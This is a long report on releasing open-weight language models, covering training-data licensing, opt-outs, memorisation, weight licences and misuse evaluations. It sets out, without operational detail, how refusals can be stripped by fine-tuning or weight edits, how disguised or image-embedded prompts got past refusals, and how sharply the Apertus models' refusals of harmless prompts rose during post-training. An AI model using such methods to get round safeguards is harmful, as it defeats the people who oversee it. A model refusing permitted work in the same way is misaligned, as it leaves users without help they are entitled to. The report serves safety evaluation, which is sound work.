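In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group, the Rights Alliance, had Books3 taken down from the site that hosted it. By then EleutherAI had trained GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia on the Pile, which contained Books3, and companies including Meta had used Books3 in their own models. The weights stayed online after the takedown. The case also gave developers an incentive to keep their sources secret, since rights holders could find the books partly because EleutherAI had listed them, and secretive developers were harder to challenge.

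EleutherAI then helped to build a replacement. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all of it in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. The sources include government documents, old books, open-access papers and software.

The hardest part was deciding which licence labels to trust. Kandpal and colleagues use the term "license laundering" for republishing a protected work under a licence that the republisher had no right to grant. The team used only sources where it was confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence, so it excluded some well-known collections, including an existing set of YouTube transcripts. It instead picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed 1.1 million of their videos. The team used a program to find ordinary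 web pages with Creative Commons markers, but on some pages the marker applied only to a photograph. It therefore checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything.

A licence on a collection can mislead too. Several large web datasets, including Ai2's Dolma and Hugging Face's FineWeb, use a licence called ODC-By, which covers the collection but not the documents in it. Their authors still hold the copyright. This matters for Apertus, because the consortium describes its data as permissively licensed but trains largely on text from such web collections. The two projects apply quite different rules:

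| Kind of text | Apertus 1.5 | Common Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web page with no open licence | Used unless the site has opted out | Excluded |
| Dataset with a non-commercial licence | Excluded | Excluded |
| Dataset with a share-alike licence, which requires adaptations to carry the same terms | Excluded | Used |
| Text written by other AI models | Used if the dataset's licence allows it | Excluded if the model trained on unlicensed text |

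The stricter rule for web pages makes models worse, though by less than critics might expect. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on their own data scored higher than those trained on the three other openly licensed collections on every test, and higher than the one trained on the Pile on all but two. The model trained on FineWeb still did better than theirs on most tests, especially those of everyday common sense, probably because openly licensed text contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport.

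The resulting Comma model, with 7 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat older models with similar compute budgets on more than half of the tests. Training a second version on 2 trillion tokens meant repeating some sources up to 16 times. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. Openly licensed text is therefore enough to train a useful small model, but there may not be enough for a large one. The Common Pile is also mostly English, so an institute that wants to serve many languages can't rely on it alone.

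### Opt-outs, personal data and memorisation

Most websites can publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated programs should not collect. Dataset builders who respect it usually check it only when they collect a page. If a newspaper blocked AI companies in 2024, collections made before then may therefore still contain its articles from 2015.

The Apertus team applied websites' later refusals of AI crawling to copies collected earlier. According to *Apertus* (2025), the developers ranked websites by how much text they contributed to two large web datasets, and took the top million for English and the top million for other languages. They downloaded each site's robots.txt as it stood in January 2025. If the file blocked any AI crawler on their list, they removed the blocked content from all their data from 2013 to 2024. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and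 4% of the tokens in other languages.

The method does not check smaller websites, and it treats a site with no available file as having agreed. A site's owner isn't always the author of its content, and a copy of an article on another site can get through the filter. Still, 8% is a small loss for an institute that wants to respect refusals.

The default for sites whose preferences are unknown matters far more. For a collection of web pages with images, Xu and colleagues calculated that removing only sites known to have opted out would discard roughly 2% of the data, while keeping only sites in their robots.txt database would discard 96%. They chose to remove only the known opt-outs. Some image datasets give only the address of a hosting service, which doesn't show what the original page's owner wanted, so they recorded that they could not check these datasets for opt-outs.

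**Personal data.** The Apertus developers searched the text for email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers, and replaced each with a neutral marker. The Common Pile team did the same for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. These searches find only items with a recognisable form, so they miss a sentence that gives a private person's name and illness. Removing every name to catch such sentences would ruin biographies and historical writing. An institute should therefore claim only to have reduced the personal data, and give people a way to report what remains, as Apertus does.

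**Verbatim memorisation.** Even lawfully collected text can cause trouble if the model repeats it word for word. To discourage this, the Apertus team used a method called Goldfish loss. A model normally learns from its error on every token, but Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ Gᵢ × log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here P is the probability that the model gives to the correct token xᵢ, Gᵢ is 0 if that token is left out and 1 otherwise, and N is the number of tokens kept. Apertus leaves out 2% of tokens. It selects them using a calculation on the preceding 50 tokens, so the same tokens are left out of every exact copy of a passage. When the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it reaches a token that it never learned to predict there, has to guess, and tends to diverge from the original.

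*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024), which introduced the method, asks models to complete passages from their training text, as the 2023 Pythia study did. It uses two measures. The exact match rate is the share of passages that the model completes without any error. Rouge-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the completion and the original, even with gaps, and a score of 1 means a perfect copy. An institute should report both, because a model that changed one word in every 50 would never produce an exact 500-token match, but any reader would recognise the copy.

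*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested Goldfish loss on passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. The models received 50 tokens of a passage and had to continue it for another 500. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model that had seen the passages 128 times scored above 0.95 on most of them. Models trained with Goldfish loss scored below 0.4 and did about as well as ordinary ones on general tests.

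This is strong evidence for exact repetitions, but the web also contains many slightly different copies of famous texts. A change in punctuation or layout alters the preceding 50 tokens, so the method may leave out different words in each copy, and the model could learn the whole text by combining the copies. Goldfish loss also does not stop a model from learning a fact about a private person and stating it in other words.

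The last step is to publish an inventory of the training data. The Apertus consortium publishes its spreadsheet of datasets and licences, along with a summary in the EU's format. Dataset authors increasingly have to publish similar information. NeurIPS (2026) now requires each submission to its dataset track to include machine-readable information on how the dataset was made, its limits and its intended use.

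An inventory can also attract users. Nextcloud, whose office software is popular with European public bodies, gives its highest ethical rating only to models that users can run themselves and whose training data is public. Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud* reports that this was one reason Nextcloud chose Olmo.

### Models trained on patient records

Hospital notes need a different approach because nobody can publish them and a model trained on them may repeat them. PhysioNet, a repository run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a tested approach. Its best-known dataset, MIMIC, contains records from a Boston hospital with names and other identifying details removed. To get access, a researcher must give their real identity and a reference, complete a course on research with human data, and sign an agreement not to identify patients or share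 the records.

PhysioNet asks researchers to treat models trained on such records as sensitive too, and to share them only through PhysioNet under the same agreement as the data. The Clinical-T5 language models, trained on MIMIC notes, are shared this way. However, anyone can download ClinicalBERT, an earlier model trained on MIMIC, from Hugging Face without any of these checks.

It is hard to say how much danger that poses. In 2021 Eric Lehman and colleagues replaced the patient names removed from MIMIC notes with invented ones, trained models like ClinicalBERT on the notes, and tried to recover which patient had which condition. Simple methods recovered little of value, but the team warned that better attacks might succeed. Newer models can also write long passages of text, unlike ClinicalBERT, so the result is only weakly reassuring about them.

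Credentialed access is a sensible default for a model trained on patient notes. It lets other scientists check the work, but it excludes people without an academic reference, and it means the institute cannot call the model open. An institute that wants a public model could instead train it on published medical papers and let hospitals adapt it privately on their own records.

### Choosing a licence for the weights

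A licence sets out what people may do with the model but cannot physically prevent other uses. According to *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023), owners enforce open licences through copyright or contract law, and the available claims differ by country. German courts have treated breaking an open-source licence as copyright infringement. In France, the owner must choose between claiming copyright infringement and claiming breach of contract.

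Copyright may not cover model weights, because it protects human creative work and a training program sets the weights' values. If a court ruled that copyright does not cover weights, a licence would probably bind only people who had agreed to it as a contract.

| Terms | What users may do | Main conditions | Can the institute enforce limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Anything, including selling products | Keep the notices and mark changed files | There are no limits on use to enforce |
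| OpenMDW | Anything, including selling products | Keep the licence and notices | There are no limits on use to enforce |
| Responsible AI licence (RAIL) | Anything except a list of banned uses | Pass the list on with every copy and adapted model | Perhaps, if it learns of the misuse |
| Non-commercial licence | Research and other non-commercial work | Varies | Mostly against established companies |
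| Apache 2.0 with a use policy | Anything the policy allows | Accept the policy before downloading | Probably only against people who accepted it |

Apache 2.0 is the safest choice for wide use because company lawyers already know it, but it was written for software and does not mention weights or training data. In 2025 the Linux Foundation published OpenMDW, a single short licence that covers a whole model release, including code, weights, data and documents. It also states that the developer claims no control over what the model produces. OpenMDW is clearer for model releases, but fewer people know it.

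RAIL licences are meant to turn principles into obligations. BigScience used one for BLOOM because, as Pistilli and colleagues argue, its charter could not be enforced without a document such as a licence. The licence forbids, among other things, using BLOOM to give medical advice. This ban may influence a company that cares about its reputation, but it will hardly deter a criminal who runs the model on a private computer, where BigScience could not see the violation. It may also stop a careful clinic from using the model for something useful.

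Non-commercial licences let an institute sell commercial rights separately, which may appeal to its technology-transfer office. They leave some uses unclear, such as research by a private hospital, and they prevent companies from building on the work.

In August 2023 Ai2 published Dolma, the training text for the first OLMo, under its own licence, ImpACT, which set conditions according to an artefact's risk. Users had to give their contact details, state their intended use, tell Ai2 about anything they made from the data, pass on the same restrictions, and avoid uses such as surveillance and disinformation. Ai2 switched Dolma to ODC-By in April 2024. It had released the OLMo weights under Apache 2.0 from the start.

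Ai2 probably switched for practical reasons. Lawyers at every university and company had to study an unfamiliar document, and a model trained on Dolma might have counted as derived from it, which would have extended the restrictions to other people's models. Ai2 would also have had to read the reports and pursue people who didn't send them. For an institute that wants others to build on its work, these were serious drawbacks to accept for limits it could rarely enforce.

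The Apertus consortium releases its weights under Apache 2.0 and also requires people to accept the use policy before downloading them. This creates a record of who agreed, which would help in a claim for breach of contract. But Apache 2.0 allows people to pass the model on, and somebody who gets it from a third party may never have seen the policy. Xu and colleagues do not claim that their documents are legally sufficient. The policy is best understood as a clear statement of what the developers consider misuse, with some legal force against the people who accepted it.

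### Terms inherited from another model

An institute that builds on someone else's model may not be free to choose the licence for the model it releases. In March 2023 a group at Stanford presented Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that could follow instructions. The group had spent less than $500 on 52,000 training examples written by an OpenAI model, and less than $100 on computing.

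The Stanford group built Alpaca from Meta's LLaMA and answers generated by an OpenAI model. Meta allowed only non-commercial use of LLaMA, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' answers to develop competing models. The group therefore limited Alpaca to academic research, also citing its lack of adequate safety measures. Because the group could not distribute LLaMA's weights, it later published only the differences between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's, which were useless to anyone without the original.

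The terms on generated text are harder to apply than those on weights. OpenAI's conditions bind its customers, but a researcher who finds the 52,000 examples online may never have agreed to them. Kandpal and colleagues add that nobody has established whether a developer may choose any licence for text from a model trained on unlicensed work. They avoided the question by excluding such text, but that is difficult for an institute that wants to train a modern chatbot.

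A more practical answer is to check, before work begins, the terms of every model that will supply weights or training examples, and to record them in the data inventory. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which generated the answers for the medical version of Olmo 2, is licensed under Apache 2.0, so this problem doesn't arise. Other terms are easy to meet but last as long as the model is in use. Meta requires anyone who distributes a model built on Llama 3.1 to put "Llama" at the start of its name, so the smaller of Ai2's first Tülu 3 models is officially called Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B.

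## Testing what the weights could be misused for

An institute that publishes weights cannot monitor how people use them, and anyone who downloads them can remove the model's refusals by training it further. How often the model declines harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to what a determined person could do with it, so the institute needs to know what the model can do without its refusals.

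Further training can greatly change a model's score on a misuse test. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before its release. One set of questions covers the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20% on it. The ordinary version of the model scored zero because it refused to answer. A copy that the researchers had trained to comply and to do better at biology scored higher than the experts.

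People without technical skills can get past the refusals too, because someone else can alter the model and publish the result. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore advise developers to assess the most that a well-resourced team could get out of the weights. The framework, from Z.ai and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, also warns that users can accidentally weaken the refusals by fine-tuning the model on harmless text.

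Refusal tests are still worth running, since most people use a model as published. They just answer a different question.

### The marginal-risk argument

Most institutes that release weights rely, openly or not, on an argument about marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models, search engines and books already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned it into a procedure. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting organised around the same subject, lists the steps:

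1. Specify the threat: who would do what, and to whom.
2. Work out how much of that harm people can already do without open models.
3. Work out how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Present evidence of what the weights would add.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Whoever decides on the release then has to weigh the added harm against the benefits.

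The second step, comparing the model with existing sources, is the easiest to skip. Researchers who show that a model will explain how a poison works, without checking whether a library book explains it equally well, have described a threat but not measured what the model adds. Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models, and that some disagreements arose because studies had covered different steps of the procedure. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still did not compare models systematically with what was already available.

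The procedure can give different answers for the same model. The table applies it to two possible misuses of Apertus 1.5.

| Step | Hacking | Propaganda in Romansh |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A criminal uses the model to plan an attack on a company | Someone floods a small language community with false news |
| Existing means | Stronger open-weight models are free to download | Several comparable models write the language badly |
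| Existing defences | Software updates, network monitoring | Readers who know each other and the local news |
| Added harm | Probably very little | Possibly some, in a small community |
| Benefits | Programming help, research | Translation and writing help that few other models offer |

For hacking, the argument strongly favours release. A criminal who can download a Kimi or Qwen model has no reason to choose Apertus.

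Romansh, a Swiss national language with some tens of thousands of speakers, is a harder case because Apertus leads there. Human raters gave the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model 77 points out of 100 for translations from German into Sursilvan, one variety of the language. EuroLLM 22B got 3.5 and Ministral 3 8B got zero, according to Xu and colleagues. Google's much larger Gemma 4 does better than those two but trails Apertus in an automatic comparison. These tests measured translation, so they are only indirect evidence about propaganda. In separate tests in several less widely used languages, the Apertus safety team could not produce text that escaped free online AI detectors. That is mildly reassuring, though few people check the posts they read with a detector.

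An institute whose models are behind in general ability can still be ahead in a specific ability that could be misused. This is more likely for biology models, where academic groups often lead.

Another weakness of the argument is that small additions accumulate. Suppose every developer accepts a release if it scores no more than 5% above the best open model so far. After ten releases at that limit, the best open model scores 63% above the starting point, although no developer approved a large increase. Wallace and colleagues warn of this in their own paper and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

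If two developers finish equally capable models in the same month, each can cite the other's release to argue that its own adds nothing. The argument is stronger for an institute that trails the companies by more than half a year. The companies will publish regardless of what the institute decides, so its restraint would do little to keep the capability out of circulation. But almost every developer except the leader can make this argument, so an institute should also set a limit that applies no matter what others have published.

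### What counts as a benefit

Supporters of open weights argue that a release can reduce harm as well as add to it. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports a joint statement from July 2026 by 32 companies and industry organisations, including Meta and OpenAI. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find weaknesses and rehearse attacks. They add that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

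Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models, but their point about defence is still good, because a hospital may not be allowed to send details of its network to an outside company. The point may not help a particular institute, though. If Apertus is too weak to help a hacker much, it probably won't help the hospital's security staff much either. An institute can't count the full defensive benefit while claiming that the model has almost no offensive ability.

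The benefits that institutes can claim with more confidence are in research, including research on safety, and in neglected languages.

### How the Apertus consortium tested version 1.5

The consortium tested its release candidates with standard benchmarks and then by hand, and outside testers also examined them. Xu and colleagues explain that performance evaluations judge a model by its average score, while in a safety evaluation a single likely and severe danger can be enough to stop a release.

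Two of the benchmarks measure knowledge and refusals separately. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, meant as a proxy for knowledge that would help someone cause mass harm. Guessing would score about 25%. The test compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, so the model can't refuse. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, which the consortium used both plain and wrapped in text that people had written to trick models into complying. The score is the share of requests the model complies with.

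| Model | WMDP: correct answers | HarmBench: successful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 51.4% | 35.2% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 53.5% | 26.5% |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 54.9% | 31.9% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 56.7% | 29.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 45.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 39.2% |

On WMDP, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus scores almost level with Llama 3.3 70B, an older Meta model that anyone can already download. On this evidence, releasing Apertus adds little marginal risk. But WMDP is a rough measure, because its scores tend to rise with general ability and carrying out an attack takes much more than knowing facts. The consortium does not treat a higher or lower score as better.

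The HarmBench scores look worse, since more than a quarter of the requests succeeded against both new Apertus models and almost none against Qwen. For the 8B model, nearly all the successes came from disguised requests, 31.5% of which worked, compared with 1.3% of plain ones. The gap with Qwen matters to a school or public office that wants to offer a chatbot, but much less to the decision to release weights, because an attacker who removes Qwen's refusals also removes its advantage.

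Harmful requests can also get past the refusals when they are partly hidden in images. In a test of this method, 38.0% of requests succeeded against the 8B model and 28.5% against the 70B model. Success rates against similar open models ranged from 18% to well over 50%.

The consortium also measured how often the models refuse requests that only sound dangerous. It used the hard subset of the OR-Bench benchmark, in which most prompts are harmless. The 8B model refused 3.6% of them after the first stage of post-training and 81.5% when finished. For the 70B model, the figure rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Because some of the prompts deserve a refusal, the consortium reports the trend and does not treat the final figure as an error rate.

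The increase in refusals is still far too large to blame on the prompts that didn't warrant refusal, since the prompts stayed the same. Most of the increase came from the training stage in which the models learned from pairs of better and worse answers. In the 8B model, that stage alone raised refusals from 7.6% to 79.0%.

The small model refuses most awkward questions from honest users but still answers a third of the disguised harmful requests. An institute that tried to improve its HarmBench score by making the model more cautious could easily make this worse. The refusals hinder legitimate users every day and give almost no protection against someone who is prepared to alter the weights.

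In the next stage, a manual evaluation, the safety team made a version of every release candidate that did not refuse requests and tested it alongside the ordinary one. The testers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian because it is less well covered and uses another alphabet. The head of safety and security then gave the decision-makers a full report and a recommendation on whether to release.

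Neither version gave useful information on military and dual-use subjects in the cases tested. For weapons, the team assumed a moderately skilled person working at home. The version without refusals wrote realistic-looking instructions, but none was complete enough to follow on its own or went beyond what is on the web.

That scenario left out biological and nuclear weapons. The team reasoned that both need equipment or materials that a person at home could not get, and that such tests matter mainly for frontier models. This is convincing for nuclear weapons but less so for biology, the field in which other developers worry most about language models, because some attackers can get more than a person at home could. The consortium did give access to the Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's centre for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. The technical report doesn't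 present the laboratory's findings separately, so readers can't tell how much they cover the omitted risks.

The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the Swiss defence department, also assessed the models' overall risk, and the security company Orange Cyberdefense tried to use them for hacking. Orange found them of limited use, and much less useful than other common open-weight models. All the outside evaluators could use the versions without refusals. Without that access, their work would not mean much for a release of weights.

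The team relied on comparisons with other models for several decisions. With its refusals removed, Apertus was no more helpful with requests connected to child sexual abuse than altered models of the same size that people can already download. On health questions, the ordinary version warned users about dangerous advice in every language except Serbian. The team decided not to block the release, partly because other common open-weight models did worse. This shows a practical weakness in the marginal-risk argument, since worse advice from other models does not make a Serbian speaker any safer when Apertus gives them bad advice.

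Outsiders can't check much of this work. The consortium keeps its test criteria private because they could help someone with bad intentions, and it provides the full report only on request. But it publishes a table of what it covered and what it missed. Self-harm, for example, got only partial coverage, and a planned test of unhealthy attachment to chatbots was not ready in time. Few developers list their omissions so plainly, and other institutes could do the same with little effort.

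### Limited capability as the main defence

Xu and colleagues write that the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is "capability limitations, rather than alignment", meaning that the models are safe to publish mostly because they are not capable enough to be dangerous.

This position is honest and, for now, probably correct. Relying on a model's limited knowledge and skill has an advantage over relying on refusals, because an attacker can remove refusals more easily than they can add knowledge or skill. The position also fits the manual evaluation, in which the versions without refusals complied with requests but gave little useful help.

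However, the developers are working hard to remove these limitations. For example, Orange reported that the models do not keep to strict output formats reliably enough to automate an attack, but ordinary users need the same reliability when a model runs a search or fills in a form. On a benchmark of such tool use, the 70B model's score rose from 58.0% in version 1.0 to 70.1% in version 1.5. The consortium wants the next version to combine tool use with step-by-step reasoning.

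The institute also wants to reduce false answers. On one test of short factual questions, the 70B model answered about 60% wrongly. A version that makes fewer of these errors will be more useful to students, and also to someone planning to poison people.

Other people can remove some of a model's limitations once its weights are released. A company that fine-tunes Apertus to handle invoices may improve its tool use and publish the result, without considering that the same improvement could help with hacking. New software around a model can also make old weights more capable. Judging a model too weak to be dangerous therefore means forecasting what people will build with it over several years.

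If an institute justifies a release by arguing that the model's capabilities are limited, its list of results that would stop the release should include the abilities that would invalidate that argument. It should repeat the tests whenever those abilities change. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting after any material change in the training data, post-training, architecture, use of tools or form of release. Under that rule, a new version of Apertus with better tool use would need a new hacking evaluation, even if its knowledge had hardly changed.

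### OpenAI's worst-case test

The Apertus team removed the refusals but does not describe training the models further to make them better at dangerous tasks. OpenAI did both before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether an attacker could train the model to reach the company's "High" level of danger, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

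In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. This was a realistic concern, because OpenAI had treated one of its hosted products, ChatGPT Agent, as High only weeks earlier.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They then acted as the attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods to make one copy of the model as good as they could at biology and another as good as they could at hacking. They never released either copy.

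The biology copy improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It matched or beat the experts on some written questions but was still worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, it scored below o3, a closed model that the company had rated below High. It scored slightly higher than existing open-weight models on some tests. In further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

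The copy trained for hacking barely improved. Without hints, every model tested, including o3, failed all the exercises in simulated computer networks. The researchers thought general faults held the model back, such as managing its time badly and giving up too early, and that training on hacking puzzles did not fix them. Newer models are much better at long tasks, so this result is probably out of date.

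OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field, and the company published the weights. It judged the added risk small but did not claim it was zero.

This is better evidence than a refusal rate or a set of quiz questions, since it measures roughly what a capable attacker would have. But the training sets were small, and most of the tests used harmless tasks as substitutes for dangerous ones. The researchers did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they probably overestimated how far ahead their own model was. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release, although it did involve outsiders.

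Few institutes could repeat OpenAI's exercise. The budget OpenAI assumed for an attacker is of the same order as the cost of the final training of Olmo 3 32B, and OpenAI also had private biology data and specialists to write questions. A cheaper approach is to rely partly on OpenAI's result. If an institute's model is clearly weaker than gpt-oss even after both have been trained not to refuse requests, an attacker would do better to start with gpt-oss, which is already public. The institute could then spend its testing budget on subjects where its model has unusual training data. It could also ask a government laboratory or a better-equipped partner to do the additional training.

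### Setting a fixed limit

An institute needs a fixed limit on how dangerous a model can be, which stays the same even when somebody else publishes a stronger model. If it only compares its model with others, it can't tell when all of them have become too dangerous.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory sets red lines, which mark outcomes it considers intolerable, and yellow lines, which serve as early warnings. A model that has crossed neither is in the green zone and can go into routine use with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and one in the red zone should not go into use until its developers have reduced the risk.

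Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied this scheme to 18 open and closed models, some with as few as 7 billion parameters. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. For biology and chemistry, the lab could not rule out that most belonged in the yellow zone, and said a firmer conclusion would require more detailed work.

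*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the assessment in February with newer models and harder hacking exercises. The models still failed at tasks that needed long planning. The update covered only models available by the end of January, and it did not cover biology and chemistry, where the first edition had left the most important question open. Neither edition lists any of the laboratory's own models among those tested.

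The scheme also needs to change for downloadable models. A developer hosting a yellow-zone model can check who the users are and filter what they send and receive, but loses these safeguards once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues therefore suggest setting the threshold for dangerous abilities lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones. In their version, a model gets a full release only if it is green and stays green when altered, while a yellow model gets a restricted or gradual release. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3, giving it to selected security partners before publishing the weights.

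The limit depends on four things weighed together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Considering society's resilience makes sense because a model that finds software flaws is less dangerous where people install updates quickly, but it also makes the limit hard to pin down. Two careful institutes could assess the same model and disagree, because no formula combines the four judgements.

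Tse and colleagues propose lighter testing for models well below the capability of the best closed models, which would include nearly every language model from an institute. This is sensible with a small budget, but the threshold again shifts as closed models improve. If they improve quickly, a model can be well below them and still be capable of serious harm.

Institutes have no common standard to follow for this testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers' safety frameworks cover similar dangers, mainly weapons of mass destruction, hacking and autonomous behaviour, but differ in where they set thresholds, how often they require testing, and how much margin they leave between a test result and the threshold.

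### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Nearly all these assessments use written tests, which don't show whether a model helps a person do real work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts.

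The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

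The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. In the AI group 4 of 77 did (5.2%), and in the internet group 5 of 76 did (6.6%). The groups did not differ significantly on any single task either. The closest to a significant difference was in growing human cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the internet group did. The AI group also took about six days less to succeed at that task.

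People with AI generally got further even when they did not finish, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The trial is fairly good evidence against AI having a very large effect on the central tasks, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish those tasks, and far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

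The models in the study often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not spot the mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because it is easier to copy a hand movement than to follow a description of one. Models that did very well on written biology tests were much less helpful in the laboratory. An institute should therefore not treat a high score on a test such as WMDP as proof that its model could help someone make a weapon.

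The trial is mildly reassuring about novices if an institute's model is weaker than the closed models of mid-2025. It doesn't cover trained biologists, who could recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. The participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one process. Those tasks could involve obstacles that AI would not remove, or planning problems that it would help with a lot.

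The trial is an even poorer guide to newer models. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems had already reduced errors in sequence analysis, one of the steps where their participants got stuck. Models that run laboratory equipment could make up for a user's lack of laboratory skill. Hong and colleagues also say that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. Anyone can repeat a written benchmark on a new model within a day, but a trial like this takes months to run and analyse, so newer models will usually have replaced the ones it tested by the time the results appear.

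## Limiting misuse before and at release

If tests show that a model could help someone do serious harm, an institute can change the model, restrict who gets it, or decide not to release it. Measures are far more useful if they still work after someone downloads the weights, and most of the protections on commercial chatbots don't. Companies screen prompts and answers with separate programs, but a person who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Refusal behavior is part of the downloaded model, but the Apertus safety team could remove it by finding and cancelling the pattern of internal values associated with refusing.

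| Measure | Does it work on a downloaded copy? | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Screening prompts and answers | No | Running the model without the screening software |
| Refusal training | Only if the user leaves the model as it is | A little further training, or a direct edit of the weights |
| Unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose certain knowledge | Briefly | At most a few hundred steps of further training |
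| Data filtering before pretraining | Partly | Longer training on the missing subject, or putting the information in the prompt |
| Gated download | No | One person passing the files on |
| Staged or delayed release | No, but it buys time beforehand | The end of the delay |
| Interface only | There is no downloaded copy | Theft or a leak |

### Filtering out knowledge of biological threats

Data filtering is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous material, so that an attacker can't extract it later. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works for knowledge related to biological weapons. The team came from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and the paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026.

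They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. The models had the same architecture as Pythia and differed mainly in which documents the team had removed. The full filter had three steps:

1. Llama 3.3 70B read 15,231 papers on subjects related to biological threats and picked out technical terms. After a second check, the team had a list of 6,178.
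2. A simple program searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained too few of them to need a closer look and went straight into the training text.
3. A small language model, trained as a classifier on about 198,000 examples, read the rest and scored how likely each was to be about the subject. The team removed those above a set score.

A simpler version of the filter skips the third step and removes everything the list flags, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In one test, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

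The full filter used 0.83% as much compute as training the model, and took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. That would cost about $8,000 at October 2026 rental prices. The compute needed for filtering depends mainly on the amount of text, so the percentage falls as models get larger. If the classifier had to process the same share of documents, filtering the 15 trillion tokens used to train the first Apertus models would take about 0.04% as much compute as training the 70-billion-parameter version. Finding experts to label examples would probably cost more than the computing.

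The team tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that the Apertus developers also used. Some of these questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the team didn't present the options together and instead measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately.

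| Test | No filter | List only | List and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| Biological threats, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25.7% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 43.9% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.4% |

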